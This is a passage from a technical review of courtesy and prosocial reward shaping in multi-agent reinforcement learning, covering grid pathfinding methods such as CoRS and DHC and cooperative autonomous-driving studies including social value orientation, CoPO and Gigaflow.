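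The program that corrects PRIMAL3's moves handles agents in order of priority, which depends on how long an agent has been travelling, how far it still has to go and a score from the network. The first two are zero for an agent parked on its goal, so it usually ranks below one that is still on its way, and the program can move it aside without any reward for yielding.

In mazes with 64 agents, PRIMAL3 solved 93.5% of problems. Without the planner's guidance in training, it solved 77.0%. Removing the messages as well reduced this to 48.0%, and removing the information about the map and blocking reduced it to 23.5%. The last test removed seven pieces of information together, so the contribution of the blocking counts is unknown.

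With 128 agents in the mazes, PRIMAL3 solved about half the problems, although nearly all the agents reached their goals. Central planners given up to 30 seconds per problem remained more reliable at that density.

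## Scoring an action by the options it leaves to neighbours

PRIMAL's blocking penalty applies only to an agent that sits on its goal and forces another into a long detour. An agent that makes a neighbour wait for one step receives no penalty. Song, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Cooperative Reward Shaping for Multi-Agent Pathfinding*, tried to cover these smaller obstructions too. Their reward, CoRS, scores every move by how well the neighbours could still do after it.

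They start from a simpler idea, which is to give each agent a share in the rewards of the others:

shaped reward = (1 − α) × own reward + α × average reward of the other agents

The cooperation coefficient α has the same role as the courtesy weight w in the yielding game. Song and colleagues take this mix of selfish and altruistic reward from *Prosocial learning agents solve generalized Stag Hunts better than selfish ones* (Peysakhovich and Lerer, 2017). *Learning to Simulate Self-Driven Particles System with Coordinated Policy Optimization* (Peng, Li and colleagues, 2021) uses a similar average over nearby vehicles in simulated traffic.

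### Why the neighbours' average reward is noisy

Song and colleagues added CoRS to an existing method called DHC, which Ma, Luo and Ma (2021), in *Distributed Heuristic Multi-Agent Path Finding with Communication*, designed for the same kind of grid problem as PRIMAL. DHC agents lose the same amount for waiting as for moving, because Ma and colleagues wanted agents to be able to stop and let others pass. Song and colleagues kept these rewards but made moving towards the goal slightly cheaper:

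| Event | Reward |
|---|---|
| Moving towards the goal | −0.070 |
| Moving away from the goal | −0.075 |
| Waiting away from the goal | −0.075 |
| Staying on the goal | 0 |
| Colliding with an agent or obstacle | −0.5 |
| Finishing | +3 |

Suppose agents 1 and 2 are close together and one pair of moves is best for both. Agent 1 makes its half of the pair. If agent 2 makes the other half, it earns −0.070, but if it runs into agent 1 instead, it earns −0.5. Agent 1's move is correct in both cases, but judged by agent 2's reward, it looks about seven times as bad in the second.

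If agent 2 makes the colliding move one time in ten, its reward averages −0.113 with a standard deviation of 0.129. If agent 1 keeps out of the way, that reward might improve by only 0.005, the difference between advancing and waiting. The random error in the average would take more than 600 repetitions to shrink to that size.

Larger groups make the problem worse. If agent 1 affects only one of n neighbours, averaging divides its effect by n but divides independent noise by only √n. With 16 neighbours, the ratio of effect to noise is a quarter of what it is with one. Summing the rewards instead of averaging them gives the same ratio. *Assigning Credit with Partial Reward Decoupling in Multi-Agent Proximal Policy Optimization* (2024) similarly finds that the variance of the learning signal grows roughly in proportion to the number of agents whose rewards are summed, so larger teams need more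 training data.

### The best reward a neighbour could still obtain

CoRS replaces what the neighbours actually earned with the most they could have earned, given agent i's action aᵢ:

courtesy term = max over the others' actions of [average of rⱼ(s, aᵢ, others' actions)]

Here s is the current situation and rⱼ is the reward of another agent j. In the collision above, agent 2 could have moved safely and earned −0.070, so agent 1's courtesy term is −0.070 whatever agent 2 does. (Agent 1's own reward still varies, since a collision costs it 0.5 as well.)

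Song and colleagues illustrate the term with two agents among obstacles. Agent 1 can get closer to its goal by moving either right or up. The table lists what agent 2 would earn from each of its five actions.

| Agent 1 moves | Agent 2: up | Down | Left | Right | Wait | Best for agent 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | −0.3 | −0.3 | −0.075 | −0.070 | −0.075 | −0.070 |
| Up | −0.3 | −0.3 | −0.075 | −0.3 | −0.075 | −0.075 |

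If agent 1 moves right, agent 2 can follow its own route by moving right too. If agent 1 moves up, the same move by agent 2 ends in a collision, and the best it can do is wait or retreat. Agent 1 earns −0.070 either way, so a selfish agent has no reason to prefer one move. With α = ½, the shaped rewards are:

- right: ½(−0.070) + ½(−0.070) = −0.070
- up: ½(−0.070) + ½(−0.075) = −0.0725

Song and colleagues report −0.140 and −0.145, which are the sums without the factor of ½. They also use −0.3 for a collision in this example, although their list of rewards has −0.5. Neither slip changes the ranking, so agent 1 still moves right.

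The example depends on the small bonus for moving towards the goal. With DHC's original rewards, advancing and waiting would both give agent 2 a reward of −0.075, so its best reward would be the same whether or not agent 1 was in its way.

Delaying agent 2 lowers agent 1's reward more over a whole journey than in a single step. In a second example, agent 1 can reach its goal in three steps by either of two routes, one of which holds up agent 2. Its selfish total is −0.21 on both routes. With the courtesy term, its total is still −0.21 on the considerate route but falls to −0.2475 on the other. The difference of 0.0375 is half the penalty for the step that agent 2 loses by waiting. This calculation applies only if the two agents remain neighbours throughout. If agent 2 were out of range by the time it made up the lost step, agent 1 would not incur that penalty.

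Finding the best combination of actions for all the other agents quickly becomes impractical, because n agents with five actions each have 5ⁿ combinations. Song and colleagues therefore count only neighbours within two grid steps, measured along rows and columns, since agents farther apart cannot collide on the next move. They also consider one neighbour at a time:

shaped reward = (1 − α)rᵢ + α × average over neighbours j of [max over aⱼ of rⱼ(s, aᵢ, aⱼ)]

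Up to 12 agents fit within two steps. Checking their actions jointly would involve about 244 million combinations, so the program checks each agent separately, which involves only 60 actions. This shortcut can overestimate the neighbours' options. If two neighbours need the same free cell, the program counts it as available to both, although one will have to wait.

The training program computes this term, and the trained agents act without it. The term covers only one move ahead, and computing it requires knowing where each neighbour is going. *Learning Altruistic Behaviours in Reinforcement Learning without External Rewards* (Franzmeyer, Malinowski and Henriques, 2021) removes the need to know others' goals by rewarding an agent for the number of situations another agent can still reach. The rewarded agent can learn to open a door for someone without knowing why they want to go through.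 But it may also keep open options that nobody needs, while CoRS rewards keeping open only those that lead towards the neighbour's goal.

CoRS changes what the agents are trying to achieve. Abboud and Gal (2026), in *ARMS*, prove for deterministic environments that a replacement reward leaves an agent's best responses unchanged if it ranks every pair of journeys in the same order as the original. CoRS deliberately breaks this condition, because it ranks agent 1's considerate route above the other while the original reward ranks them equally. Abboud and Gal's method learns a more frequent reward from a sparse one and is meant to preserve the original ranking. But when their pathfinding agents explored too little, the learned reward could reinforce moving back and forth, and more exploration reduced the problem.

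### What the theorem guarantees

Song and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, an agent maximising the CoRS reward also chooses a move that is best for the group. They call this the individual-global-max condition, meaning that each side's best choice for itself forms part of the best joint choice. Their Theorem 1 assumes that:

- α is exactly ½;
- moving and waiting away from the goal earn the same negative reward, and a collision earns less;
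- no agent reaches its goal during the period in question;
- all the other agents act as a single agent that cooperates fully and never collides with itself.

The last assumption treats the other agents as one agent, which removes most of the coordination problem. Separate agents may each choose a sensible plan that does not fit the others' plans. Song and colleagues acknowledge that the assumption describes how the other agents would ideally behave.

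The second and third assumptions weaken the result, because together they mean that every agent earns the same amount for every step without a collision. Two agents that wait for each other throughout the period therefore score as well as two that pass smoothly, so the theorem does not rule out deadlock. The rewards in the experiments do favour progress, so they do not quite meet the theorem's conditions.

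The theorem also does not determine which agent yields. It shows that each best move by one side has a matching best move by the other, but the other side may choose a different one. In the yielding game, CoRS assumes that the other agent will respond as well as it can, so it counts going as a loss of 2 to the other agent and yielding as no loss. With α = ½, each agent then goes with probability 3/13 in the symmetric equilibrium, the same as at w = 1 in the original game. Both agents yield in 59% of meetings.

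### Choosing the weight on neighbours

Song and colleagues tuned α by trial. They changed it slightly, measured how the agents' total reward changed, moved α in the better direction and trained the existing network a little further. They ended with α = 0.1675.

At this value, an agent weighs its own reward about five times as heavily as its neighbours' average. Leaving aside discounting and the reward for finishing, it gains by giving up one step only if this saves its neighbours an average of about five steps. An agent parked on its goal has little reason to leave, because a blocked neighbour lowers its reward by at most 0.0126 a step, about a fifth of what it would lose by making one move. In PRIMAL, the penalty for one step of blocking is nearly seven times the penalty for one move.

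*Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas* (2025) describes a similar search, but its purpose is to find the largest share of their own rewards that agents can keep while still cooperating. Agents start out selfish and exchange a growing share of their rewards until they begin to cooperate. Song and colleagues' α is the value that worked best in their tuning, which may not be the smallest that produces courteous behaviour.

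### Tests with and without the courtesy term

Song and colleagues compared DHC with and without CoRS on random maps where obstacles filled 30% of the cells. Each setting had 200 test cases, with a limit of 256 steps on the smaller map and 386 on the larger. The table also includes DCC, a competing method from *Learning Selective Communication for Multi-Agent Path Finding* (2021). A DCC agent requests information from a neighbour only if removing that neighbour from view would change the agent's next move.

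| Map | Agents | Success: DHC | Success: DHC with CoRS | Success: DCC | Steps: DHC | Steps: DHC with CoRS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 × 40 | 16 | 94% | 100% | 98% | 86.87 | 68.48 |
| 40 × 40 | 32 | 92% | 96% | 94% | 115.72 | 95.42 |
| 40 × 40 | 64 | 64% | 89% | 91% | 179.69 | 151.02 |
| 80 × 80 | 64 | 87% | 93% | 92% | 183.44 | 153.06 |
| 80 × 80 | 128 | 40% | 83% | 81% | 213.75 | 193.50 |

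CoRS raised DHC's success rate by 25 percentage points with 64 agents on the smaller map and by 43 points with 128 agents on the larger one. With 200 cases per setting, gains this large are very unlikely to be due to chance. CoRS brought DHC to about the level of DCC, which uses a more complex communication system, and the differences of one or two points between the two could easily be due to chance.

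The step counts are harder to interpret. With 64 agents on the smaller map, CoRS cut the average by 16%, from 179.69 to 151.02. But Ma and colleagues had reported 147.26 steps for the original DHC in the same setting, fewer than either. The original DHC also took fewer steps than Song and colleagues' version in every other setting Ma and colleagues tested, so the later version was probably weaker. Song and colleagues' comparison is still informative because they trained both policies in the same general way, but CoRS might add less to a stronger version of DHC.

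It is also unclear how failed runs count toward the averages, so the success rates are the safer measure. With 128 agents, DHC failed in 60% of cases. If each failure had counted as the full 386 steps, the failures alone would have brought the average to 232, but the reported average is 213.75.

The tests also do not isolate the feature that distinguishes CoRS from a plain average of neighbours' rewards. With ten agents on a small map, CoRS gave a much lower training loss, which means the network's predictions were closer to their targets. This is expected, because a less noisy reward is easier to predict. Song and colleagues give no success rates for agents trained with the plain average, and less noise does not always produce better agents. In *Marginal-Contribution Policy Gradients under Filtered Feedback for Multi-Agent LLMs* (2026), a less noisy signal did not improve the training of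 three language-model agents, but the shared reward there was only about 1.4 times as noisy as that signal.

Song and colleagues also fine-tuned the CoRS policy over several rounds while adjusting α. They do not report giving DHC the same extra training, so that training may account for part of the gain.

For agents that cannot communicate, the most important limitation is that these results do not show what the reward does without messages. Every DHC agent in the tests, with or without CoRS, could exchange messages with up to two neighbours. Ma and colleagues had earlier removed messages from DHC and found little difference with four or eight agents, but much lower success with 64 on the smaller map and 128 on the larger. CoRS helped most in these same two settings. The courtesy reward may have taught agents to use messages better, or to do something they could do without them. Training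 the message-free version of DHC with CoRS would help to distinguish these explanations.

### Shared rewards without messages

Zhao, Zhuang and colleagues (2023), in *Multi-Agent Path Finding via Reinforcement Learning with Hybrid Reward*, tested a shared reward on agents that act only on their own observations. Each agent has one network that learns from its own reward and another that learns from a team reward, which counts arrivals and collisions across the whole group. The agent picks the action with the highest weighted sum of the two networks' estimates. Because the networks are separate, noise from the rest of the team does not directly disturb what the agent learns about its own route.

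With eight agents and obstacles in 20% of cells, this method succeeded in 91% of cases, compared with 48% for PRIMAL. With 32 agents, the success rates were 21% and 9%, and they fell to 1% and 0% when obstacles filled 30% of cells. The two methods differ in more than their rewards, so the team reward may not explain the whole gap. The team reward also did not keep large groups moving in tight spaces.

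The agents in Peysakhovich and Lerer's experiments did not exchange messages either. They played the stag hunt, where two players each choose between hunting a stag and foraging. In one version, foraging always earns 1 and hunting together earns 2 each, but hunting alone earns a lower amount, g. Both players prefer hunting together, yet if g is low enough, selfish learners tend to settle on foraging because a little doubt about the partner makes hunting too risky. In *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (2025), language-model agents playing a repeated stag hunt likewise settled on the safe but worse outcome in 90% of baseline runs.

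Peysakhovich and Lerer calculate how confident a player must be that its partner will hunt before hunting becomes worthwhile. For these payoffs, the threshold is:

p* = (1 − α)(1 − g)/(2 − g)

If g = −2, a selfish player will hunt only if it thinks the chance that its partner will hunt is above 75%. For a player that weighs both rewards equally (α = ½), the threshold is 37.5%, so it starts hunting sooner and its partner learns that hunting is safe. In simulations of this game, making one player prosocial worked almost as well as making both prosocial.

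The effect was weaker in more complicated games. When five players formed a star-shaped network, making only the central one prosocial greatly improved the chance that everyone would hunt, but a single prosocial player had little influence when all the players were connected to each other. In a game where the lowest effort among five players determined the group's success, coordination remained poor even when all five were prosocial. In a grid version of the hunt, where the stag chased the nearest player, a single prosocial player helped little because it kept meeting the stag alone and learned to avoid it.

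Peysakhovich and Lerer also warn that prosocial rewards can slow learning by adding noise when agents have little effect on one another, which is the problem CoRS addresses. A narrow corridor adds a further difficulty because the robots need to make opposite choices. In a stag hunt, players agree on the best outcome and reach it by making the same choice, so one prosocial player can lead the other there. In a corridor, a prosocial robot can still help by yielding to a selfish one, but two equally prosocial robots face the same tie as in the yielding game.

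## Courtesy and concern for others in self-driving cars

Two cars on a road seldom have exactly equal claims to go first, as two robots meeting in a corridor do, because one car is usually already in the lane the other has to enter or has priority under traffic law. The harder problem is how much a self-driving car may delay another driver to save time itself. Researchers have accounted for that delay in two ways. A courtesy cost penalizes the car for any inconvenience it causes, while social value orientation gives the car a share in the rewards of the vehicles around it.

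### The courtesy cost

Sun, Zhan and colleagues (2018), in *Courteous Autonomous Cars*, observed that self-driving cars were becoming more aggressive as their planning improved. A car that only predicts where people are going tends to keep out of their way. A car that also predicts how they will react can work out that the driver behind will brake if it cuts in, so it cuts in. Sun and colleagues added a term to the cost that the car minimises:

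total cost = own cost + λ × courtesy cost

courtesy cost = max(0, other driver's cost under the car's plan − other driver's cost in a baseline case)

A driver's cost combines speed, comfort, safety and distance from the goal, and λ sets the weight on courtesy. Because of the max, the car gets no credit for making the other driver better off than in the baseline. Sun and colleagues base this choice on prospect theory, which holds that people weigh losses more heavily than equal gains.

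This car plans its actions rather than learning them by reinforcement. Every tenth of a second, it considers plans for the next second, predicts the human driver's best response to each, and carries out the first step of the plan with the lowest cost. It exchanges no messages with the driver, but Sun and colleagues assume that it knows the driver's cost function, which a real car would have to estimate.

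They tested the planner in a simulation at one-tenth scale. In one test, the car had to merge in front of a human driver when both were travelling at 0.85 m/s, or 8.5 m/s on a full-size road. Without the courtesy term, the car left such a small gap that the driver had to brake. As λ increased, the gap grew until the driver could keep a steady speed. When both started at 0.9 m/s, the selfish car still cut in, but the courteous one slowed down and merged behind. A courteous car turning left also waited in the middle of the intersection for an oncoming driver instead of forcing the driver to brake.

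### Choosing the baseline

Sun and colleagues tried three baselines, in which the self-driving car is not on the road, does everything it can to help the human driver, or carries on as before. The choice of baseline makes no difference in the merge and the left turn, because the human driver proceeds undisturbed in all three cases, but it matters when a human driver wants to turn right into the path of a car coming from the left.

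An example with invented costs shows why. The driver's cost is 1 if the car lets the driver turn at once and 4 if the driver has to slow down. Braking adds 3 to the car's cost, and λ is 2.

| Baseline | Driver's baseline cost | Car's total cost if it carries on | Car's total cost if it brakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car absent | 1 | 2 × (4 − 1) = 6 | 3 |
| Car helps | 1 | 2 × (4 − 1) = 6 | 3 |
| Car carries on | 4 | 0 | 3 |

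The car brakes under the first two baselines and carries on under the third, as it did in the simulation.

The baseline affects the car's choice only if some plan would bring the driver's cost below it. Otherwise, the formula subtracts the same amount from the cost of every plan at any given moment, so the same plan still has the lowest cost. The helpful baseline is by definition the lowest cost the driver could have, so no plan can go below it. With that baseline, the car chooses exactly as if its total included λ times the driver's whole cost. Sun and colleagues had rejected that simpler formula because they thought it might make the car too cautious.

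In another scenario, an obstacle forced the car to use an oncoming driver's lane. The courteous car waited for the driver to pass. When there was a vehicle behind it and λ was high enough, the car first reversed to keep that vehicle out of the driver's way. Sun and colleagues accept that this may not be practical on real roads. The car was courteous only to the human driver, so delaying the vehicle behind added nothing to its courtesy cost.

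### Do human drivers behave this way?

Sun and colleagues also examined 153 recorded lane changes on Interstate 80 in California. They used inverse reinforcement learning, which finds the cost function that best explains observed behaviour. They fitted one cost function with the courtesy term and one without it to 100 of the lane changes. On the remaining 53, the version with courtesy produced paths closer to the drivers' actual paths and left more space for the driver behind.

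This supports the courtesy term as a way to predict driving, but it is weaker evidence about drivers' motives, because someone who leaves a large gap for fear of a rear-end collision would produce similar data. When Sun and colleagues added the term, the weight on keeping to the speed limit also fell about a hundredfold, and the weight on smooth acceleration rose by about as much. They also warn that a λ learned from people may not suit a self-driving car.

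### Social value orientation on a highway merge

Social value orientation comes from psychology, where researchers use it to describe how people weigh their own outcomes against other people's. It expresses the balance as an angle φ:

reward = cos(φ) × own reward + sin(φ) × others' reward

At φ = 0° only the car's own reward counts, at 90° only the others' reward counts, and at 45° the two count equally. The angle is equivalent to the courtesy weight w in the yielding game, where 45° corresponds to w = 0.5. The weight that worked best for CoRS, 0.1675, corresponds to about 11°.

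A car on a highway has three cars behind it when another vehicle approaches on the ramp. The car can hold its speed, ease off or brake hard. To use invented numbers, if the car eases off, it loses 1 point, the merging vehicle gains 6 and the cars behind lose 3 in total. If it brakes hard, it loses 6, the merging vehicle gains 10 and the cars behind lose 6 in total.

| Action | Own reward | Others' reward | Total at 0° | Total at 45° | Total at 90° |
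|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hold speed | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Ease off | −1 | +3 | −1 | +1.41 | +3 |
| Brake hard | −6 | +4 | −6 | −1.41 | +4 |

The selfish car holds its speed, and the car at 45° eases off. The car at 90° brakes hard, which gains the others 1 more point than easing off would but loses the car 5 more of its own. Easing off has the highest total for every angle between about 18° and 79°, so the designer does not need to set φ precisely in this example.

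### Altruistic cars in simulated merges

*Altruistic Maneuver Planning for Cooperative Autonomous Vehicles Using Multi-agent Advantage Actor-Critic* (Toghi, Valiente et al., 2021) compared cars trained at 0° and 45° in this kind of merge. A simulated human driver had to join a highway carrying both autonomous and human-driven cars. The autonomous cars trained for 30,000 episodes and were tested over 3,000. As a worst case, the researchers assumed none of the human drivers would help.

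When the autonomous cars were selfish, the merging vehicle usually crashed after about 220 metres or got stuck on the ramp. When they were altruistic, it typically merged safely and travelled about 450 metres. The altruistic car nearest the ramp learned to make room by slowing down or changing lanes. In one example, it moved over for the merging vehicle, then changed lanes again to regain speed.

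The same group used four autonomous and 20 human-driven cars in *Social Coordination and Altruism in Autonomous Driving* (Toghi, Valiente and colleagues, 2021). They separated concern for human drivers from concern for other autonomous cars. When the autonomous cars cared only about each other, human drivers failed to merge in most episodes, just as they did among selfish cars. With both kinds of concern, most merges succeeded, but only if all four autonomous cars were altruistic:

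| Altruistic cars | Failed merges | Episodes with a crash | Average distance travelled |
|---|---|---|---|
| One of four | 74.4% | 74.5% | 268.5 m |
| All four | 12.2% | 12.8% | 334.4 m |

One car can slow down to open a gap, but the cars ahead of it may also have to speed up. Toghi and colleagues designed the scenario so that no car could make enough room alone.

The simulation makes altruism look especially valuable because vehicles cannot stop on the highway or the ramp. A merging driver cannot wait for a later gap, and one who fails to merge hits the barrier at the end, so failed merges and crashes are largely the same events counted twice.

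The reward also includes a bonus for a successful merge, which Toghi and colleagues report has about ten times the influence of the other terms. The bonus belongs to the social part of the reward, so a car at 0° never receives it. Much of the improvement may come from rewarding the cars directly for getting one vehicle onto the highway, and less from a general concern for other drivers. The published comparisons do not separate these effects.

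To find the best level of altruism, Toghi and colleagues trained cars at many angles from 0° to 90° and compared their rates of crashes and failed merges, giving both equal weight. An angle between the extremes worked best. They plot the results but do not state the best angle. It would not carry over directly to other designs, because their reward adds up the rewards of the other vehicles, with nearer ones counting for more, instead of averaging them. The same angle therefore puts more total weight on others in heavier traffic.

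### When other drivers are aggressive

In a follow-up, *Robustness and Adaptability of Reinforcement Learning based Cooperative Autonomous Driving* (Valiente, Toghi and colleagues, 2022), four autonomous cars shared the road with 18 simulated human drivers whose style was conservative, moderate or aggressive. The autonomous cars' altruism helped most among aggressive drivers and less among conservative ones, who let the merging vehicle in anyway.

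Cars that had trained among conservative drivers did badly among aggressive ones. Valiente and colleagues think these cars had learned to rely on the human drivers to yield. Cars trained among moderate drivers, or a mixture of all three kinds, adapted better.

A related chapter, *Learning-based social coordination to improve safety and robustness of cooperative autonomous vehicles* (Valiente, Toghi and colleagues, 2022), repeats the comparison between one altruistic car and four. Among aggressive drivers, crashes occurred in 24.1% of episodes with one altruistic car and 0.2% with four. Among conservative drivers, the figures were 2.3% and 0%.

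The very low crash rates are due to both altruism and a safety check that rejects any action likely to cause an imminent collision. An earlier altruistic design from the same group crashed in 3.1% of episodes among aggressive drivers, and Valiente and colleagues credit the safety check with the improvement.

The autonomous cars in all of these merging studies share their observations by radio, which lets them detect vehicles hidden from their own sensors, but they do not share their intended actions. None of the studies reports how the cars perform without shared observations, so the results may not apply to cars that rely entirely on their own sensors.

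### Tuning the weight during training

The cars in Coordinated Policy Optimization (CoPO), by Peng and colleagues, do not communicate. Each car chooses its actions based on its speed, position and route, and on 72 simulated laser measurements of its surroundings. During training, CoPO combines each car's own reward with the average reward of the vehicles within 10 metres, using the same cosine and sine weights as social value orientation.

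Training a new set of cars for every possible angle would be slow, so CoPO adjusts φ as the cars learn:

1. Each car draws its φ from a bell curve that starts centred on zero.
2. The program updates the driving policy to increase the cars' combined rewards.
3. It estimates whether this update also increased the average reward of all the cars on the road.
4. It shifts the bell curve towards the values of φ that helped and adjusts its width.

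The calculation in steps 3 and 4 uses the chain rule:

effect of φ on overall reward = effect of the policy change on overall reward × effect of φ on the policy change

Peng and colleagues tested CoPO in five simulated traffic scenes and trained each version eight times. The table gives the average share of cars that reached their destinations. In the "φ near zero" version, φ varied slightly around zero and the program did not tune it.

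| Scene | Initial cars | Own reward only | φ near zero | Neighbours' reward only | φ tuned (CoPO) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roundabout | 40 | 70.8% | 62.4% | 65.7% | 73.7% |
| Intersection | 30 | 60.5% | 70.2% | 66.8% | 79.0% |
| Tollgate | 40 | 82.9% | 60.5% | 57.3% | 86.1% |
| Bottleneck | 20 | 72.4% | 71.3% | 71.6% | 79.7% |
| Parking lot | 10 | 61.1% | 59.1% | 6.3% | 65.0% |

The clearest gain was at the intersection, which had no traffic lights. Selfish cars rushed into the middle and blocked one another, while CoPO cars learned to yield and queue. In other scenes, some reversed to make room. The three-point gain at the roundabout was small compared with the variation between training runs.

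Selfish cars still succeeded fairly often. A crash ends a car's own journey, so driving policies can learn to yield without a courtesy term. Caring only about neighbours worked worst in the parking lot, where a car gained nothing from reaching its own destination.

The results do not show exactly how much the tuning contributed. With φ near zero, cars should behave almost like selfish ones, yet their success rate at the tollgate was 22 percentage points lower. Some other difference in training must also matter, perhaps the random variation in φ or the separate estimates of a car's own and its neighbours' rewards.

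### Who counts as a neighbour

A 10-metre radius leaves out many vehicles that a car affects. At 10 m/s, a car covers that distance in one second, so a vehicle two seconds away along its path does not yet count. In a queue, the radius may include only the next car or two, even though the whole queue has to wait.

Which drivers the reward counts can change what a car does. In the highway example, a reward that ignored the three cars behind would make hard braking the best action at any angle above 51°, instead of 79°. The car would look more considerate towards the merging driver only because its reward left out the people behind, whom the braking makes worse off.

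When Peng and colleagues trained cars directly on the average reward of all the vehicles, none reached its destination in any of the five scenes. They attribute this to the difficulty of connecting one car's actions with an average over so many others, which is the same kind of noise that CoRS tries to reduce. CoPO uses the overall average only to tune φ and uses a local reward for driving.

### The delay to traffic behind

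Toghi and colleagues considered the objection that an altruistic car may hold up a line of traffic to let one vehicle in. They found that both human-driven and autonomous cars travelled farther on average when the autonomous cars were altruistic. The gaps between the following cars absorbed some of the braking, so only a limited number of them slowed down.

This average does not show how much time the cars directly behind lost. It also compares altruistic cars with selfish ones whose behaviour usually led to a crash on the ramp. On a road where the merging driver could stop and wait, yielding would prevent fewer crashes, and the delay to the cars behind would matter more.

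*When Altruism Meets Autonomy* (2026), which models a traffic bottleneck, includes this wider delay in the cost. Each vehicle's cost is cos(θ) times its own delay plus sin(θ) times its marginal social cost, the rate at which total delay rises as more vehicles of its kind use the road. For example, suppose 20 cars a minute pass through a bottleneck, each is delayed by 20 seconds, and every extra car per minute adds one second to everyone's delay. One more car is delayed by about 20 seconds and adds one second for each of the other 20, so its marginal social cost is about 40 seconds.

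The model also allows angles above 90°, labelled extreme altruism. At these angles the cosine is negative, so a driver treats their own delay as a benefit.

Concern for others can also help cars choose between roads. *Autonomous vehicles need social awareness to find optima in multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Psarou, Gorczyca and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulation in which cars chose between a short route where they had to give way and a slightly longer one where they had priority. Adding a social term to the autonomous cars' reward helped them reach the best solution sooner. The study concerns how cars learn to spread out over a network and does not test yielding at the junction itself.

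### Exploiting a car that yields

If drivers learn that self-driving cars always give way, they may start to push in front of them. Valiente and colleagues warn in their chapter that people could take advantage of overcautious cars like this, but they do not test it. Their simulated drivers follow fixed rules and do not learn from how the autonomous cars treat them. The planner in *Courteous Autonomous Cars* goes further and treats the human driver as someone who only responds to the car and never tries to influence it.

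In the nearest test among these studies, Peng and colleagues replaced some of their cars with rule-based ones. When a quarter of the cars at the tollgate were rule-based, the success rate fell from 82.9% to 43.6% with selfish training but only from 86.1% to 85.7% with CoPO. In the parking lot, however, CoPO's success rate fell from 65.0% to 38.5% when three quarters of the cars were rule-based, and selfish training did better at 49.7%. Getting out of the parking lot often depends on cars making room for each other, but the rules covered cruising, changing lanes and emergency stops. The rule-based cars could be uncooperative, but they could not learn to exploit a polite neighbour.

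A driver who pushes in can leave the yielding car better off by breaking the tie between them. In the yielding game, two selfish agents each had an average cost of 3.85. If one always goes and the other always yields, the cost falls to 0 for the one that goes and 2 for the one that yields.

The car is worse off when it has to yield to one driver after another. If each approaching driver has a 50% chance of going first, one driver on average will pass before the car gets its turn. At 90% the average is nine, and at 100% the car never gets a turn. A passenger might accept the first delay but not the ones that follow.

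Neither social value orientation nor CoPO protects against this, because a pushy driver's reward counts just as much as a patient driver's. The courtesy cost offers some protection with the third baseline, since a car that carries on as before is not penalised for inconveniencing a driver who would have had to slow down anyway. Another possible defence is to estimate how each driver tends to behave. *An Evolutionary Game-Theoretic Merging Decision-Making Considering Social Acceptance for Autonomous Driving* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) combines estimates of driving style with a merging method that continually balances the benefits to the autonomous car and to vehicles on the main road.

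## Self-play driving without a courtesy reward

Peng and colleagues trained selfish cars, whose reward ignored every other car's delay, and these still got through a busy intersection about 60% of the time. Since 2025, researchers have trained driving policies with rewards of this kind on far more simulated traffic, so their results can show how much yielding develops without a courtesy term.

### Gigaflow's reward terms

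In *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*, Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues (2025) trained a policy in Gigaflow, a fast simulator that places up to 150 road users on one map. A single neural network controls all of them, and together they drove 1.6 billion simulated kilometres during training. Each agent observes the positions, sizes and velocities of the 20 nearest agents, but not their destinations.

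At the start of each episode, the program draws a set of reward weights for each agent and includes them in that agent's input. One network therefore learns a range of driving styles, and a designer can choose a style after training by setting the weights. Agents cannot see one another's weights, so each has to handle both cautious and aggressive drivers. The table lists the reward terms and gives a range for each weight that varies.

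| Event | Reward |
|---|---|
| Reaching a waypoint or the destination | +1 |
| Colliding | −(c + 0.1 × speed in m/s), with c from 0 to 3 |
| Leaving the road | 0 to −3 |
| Crossing a stop line at a red light | 0 to −1 |
| Accelerating, braking or turning too sharply | 0 to −0.1 per limit exceeded |
| Facing against the lane's direction | Small penalty that grows with speed |
| Straying from the preferred position in the lane | Small penalty that grows with distance |
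| Reversing | −0.00025 to −0.0075 per second |
| Driving along the lane faster than 2.5 m/s | Up to +0.0025 per second |
| Time spent moving | −0.000025 per second |

Only the collision penalty involves other road users, and no term rewards a car for letting someone through. The closest is the time penalty in the last row, which stops when the car is stationary. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues designed it to make agents more willing to wait at lights and intersections. But a waiting car avoids a penalty of only 0.000025 points a second and misses a bonus for moving that is up to a hundred times as large, so the two terms together still favour moving.

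The paper's main text mentions a penalty for running stop signs, but the definition in its appendix covers only red lights.

### Learning to wait from collision penalties

A collision penalty can make waiting worthwhile because waiting reduces a car's reward by much less than the penalty would. Suppose a car has one goal left, worth 1 point, and can either wait ten seconds for a gap or pull out at once. Gigaflow's discount factor is 0.999 per step of 0.3 seconds, so the delay reduces the value of the goal by about 3%. The car also misses at most 0.025 points in bonuses for moving, so it loses no more than 0.06 points in total.

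A car loses between 1 and 4 points for a collision at 10 m/s, depending on its weight c. If waiting removes the danger, the most careful car should wait whenever pulling out carries more than about a 1.5% risk of a collision, and the least careful car should wait when the risk is above about 6%.

Peng and colleagues' cars had a similar reason to slow down, since a crash ended their journey. But they also learned to cut in front of others, which benefits only the car that does it. A car rewarded only for its own journey yields when the other car is likely to keep going and pushes in when the other is likely to brake.

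The collision penalty gives both cars the same reason to wait, so it does not determine which one goes first, and both could stay stopped. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues found that the bonus for moving helped them train policies that were better at avoiding gridlock. They also had to cap red lights at ten seconds during training, because discounting could make it worthwhile to run longer ones. The trained cars still waited at much longer red lights in later tests.

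Merging took a lot of practice. In one test, the same policy drove every car, and an obstruction forced several lanes of traffic into one. Early in training, the cars left their lanes and crashed. Later, only those already on the right got through, and cars in the leftmost lane usually failed. After about 90 million kilometres of training, every car got through in all 100 runs without an incident. A harder test, in which three streams had to merge without traffic lights, took the full 1.6 billion kilometres.

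With every car set to drive cautiously, the trained policy averaged 3 million kilometres between incidents in simulation. All the cars ran the same policy, so the figure does not show how they would manage among other kinds of drivers. To prepare the policy for less predictable drivers, Cusumano-Towner and colleagues trained it with up to 5% of agents occasionally blind to other vehicles and up to 10% braking sharply for no reason.

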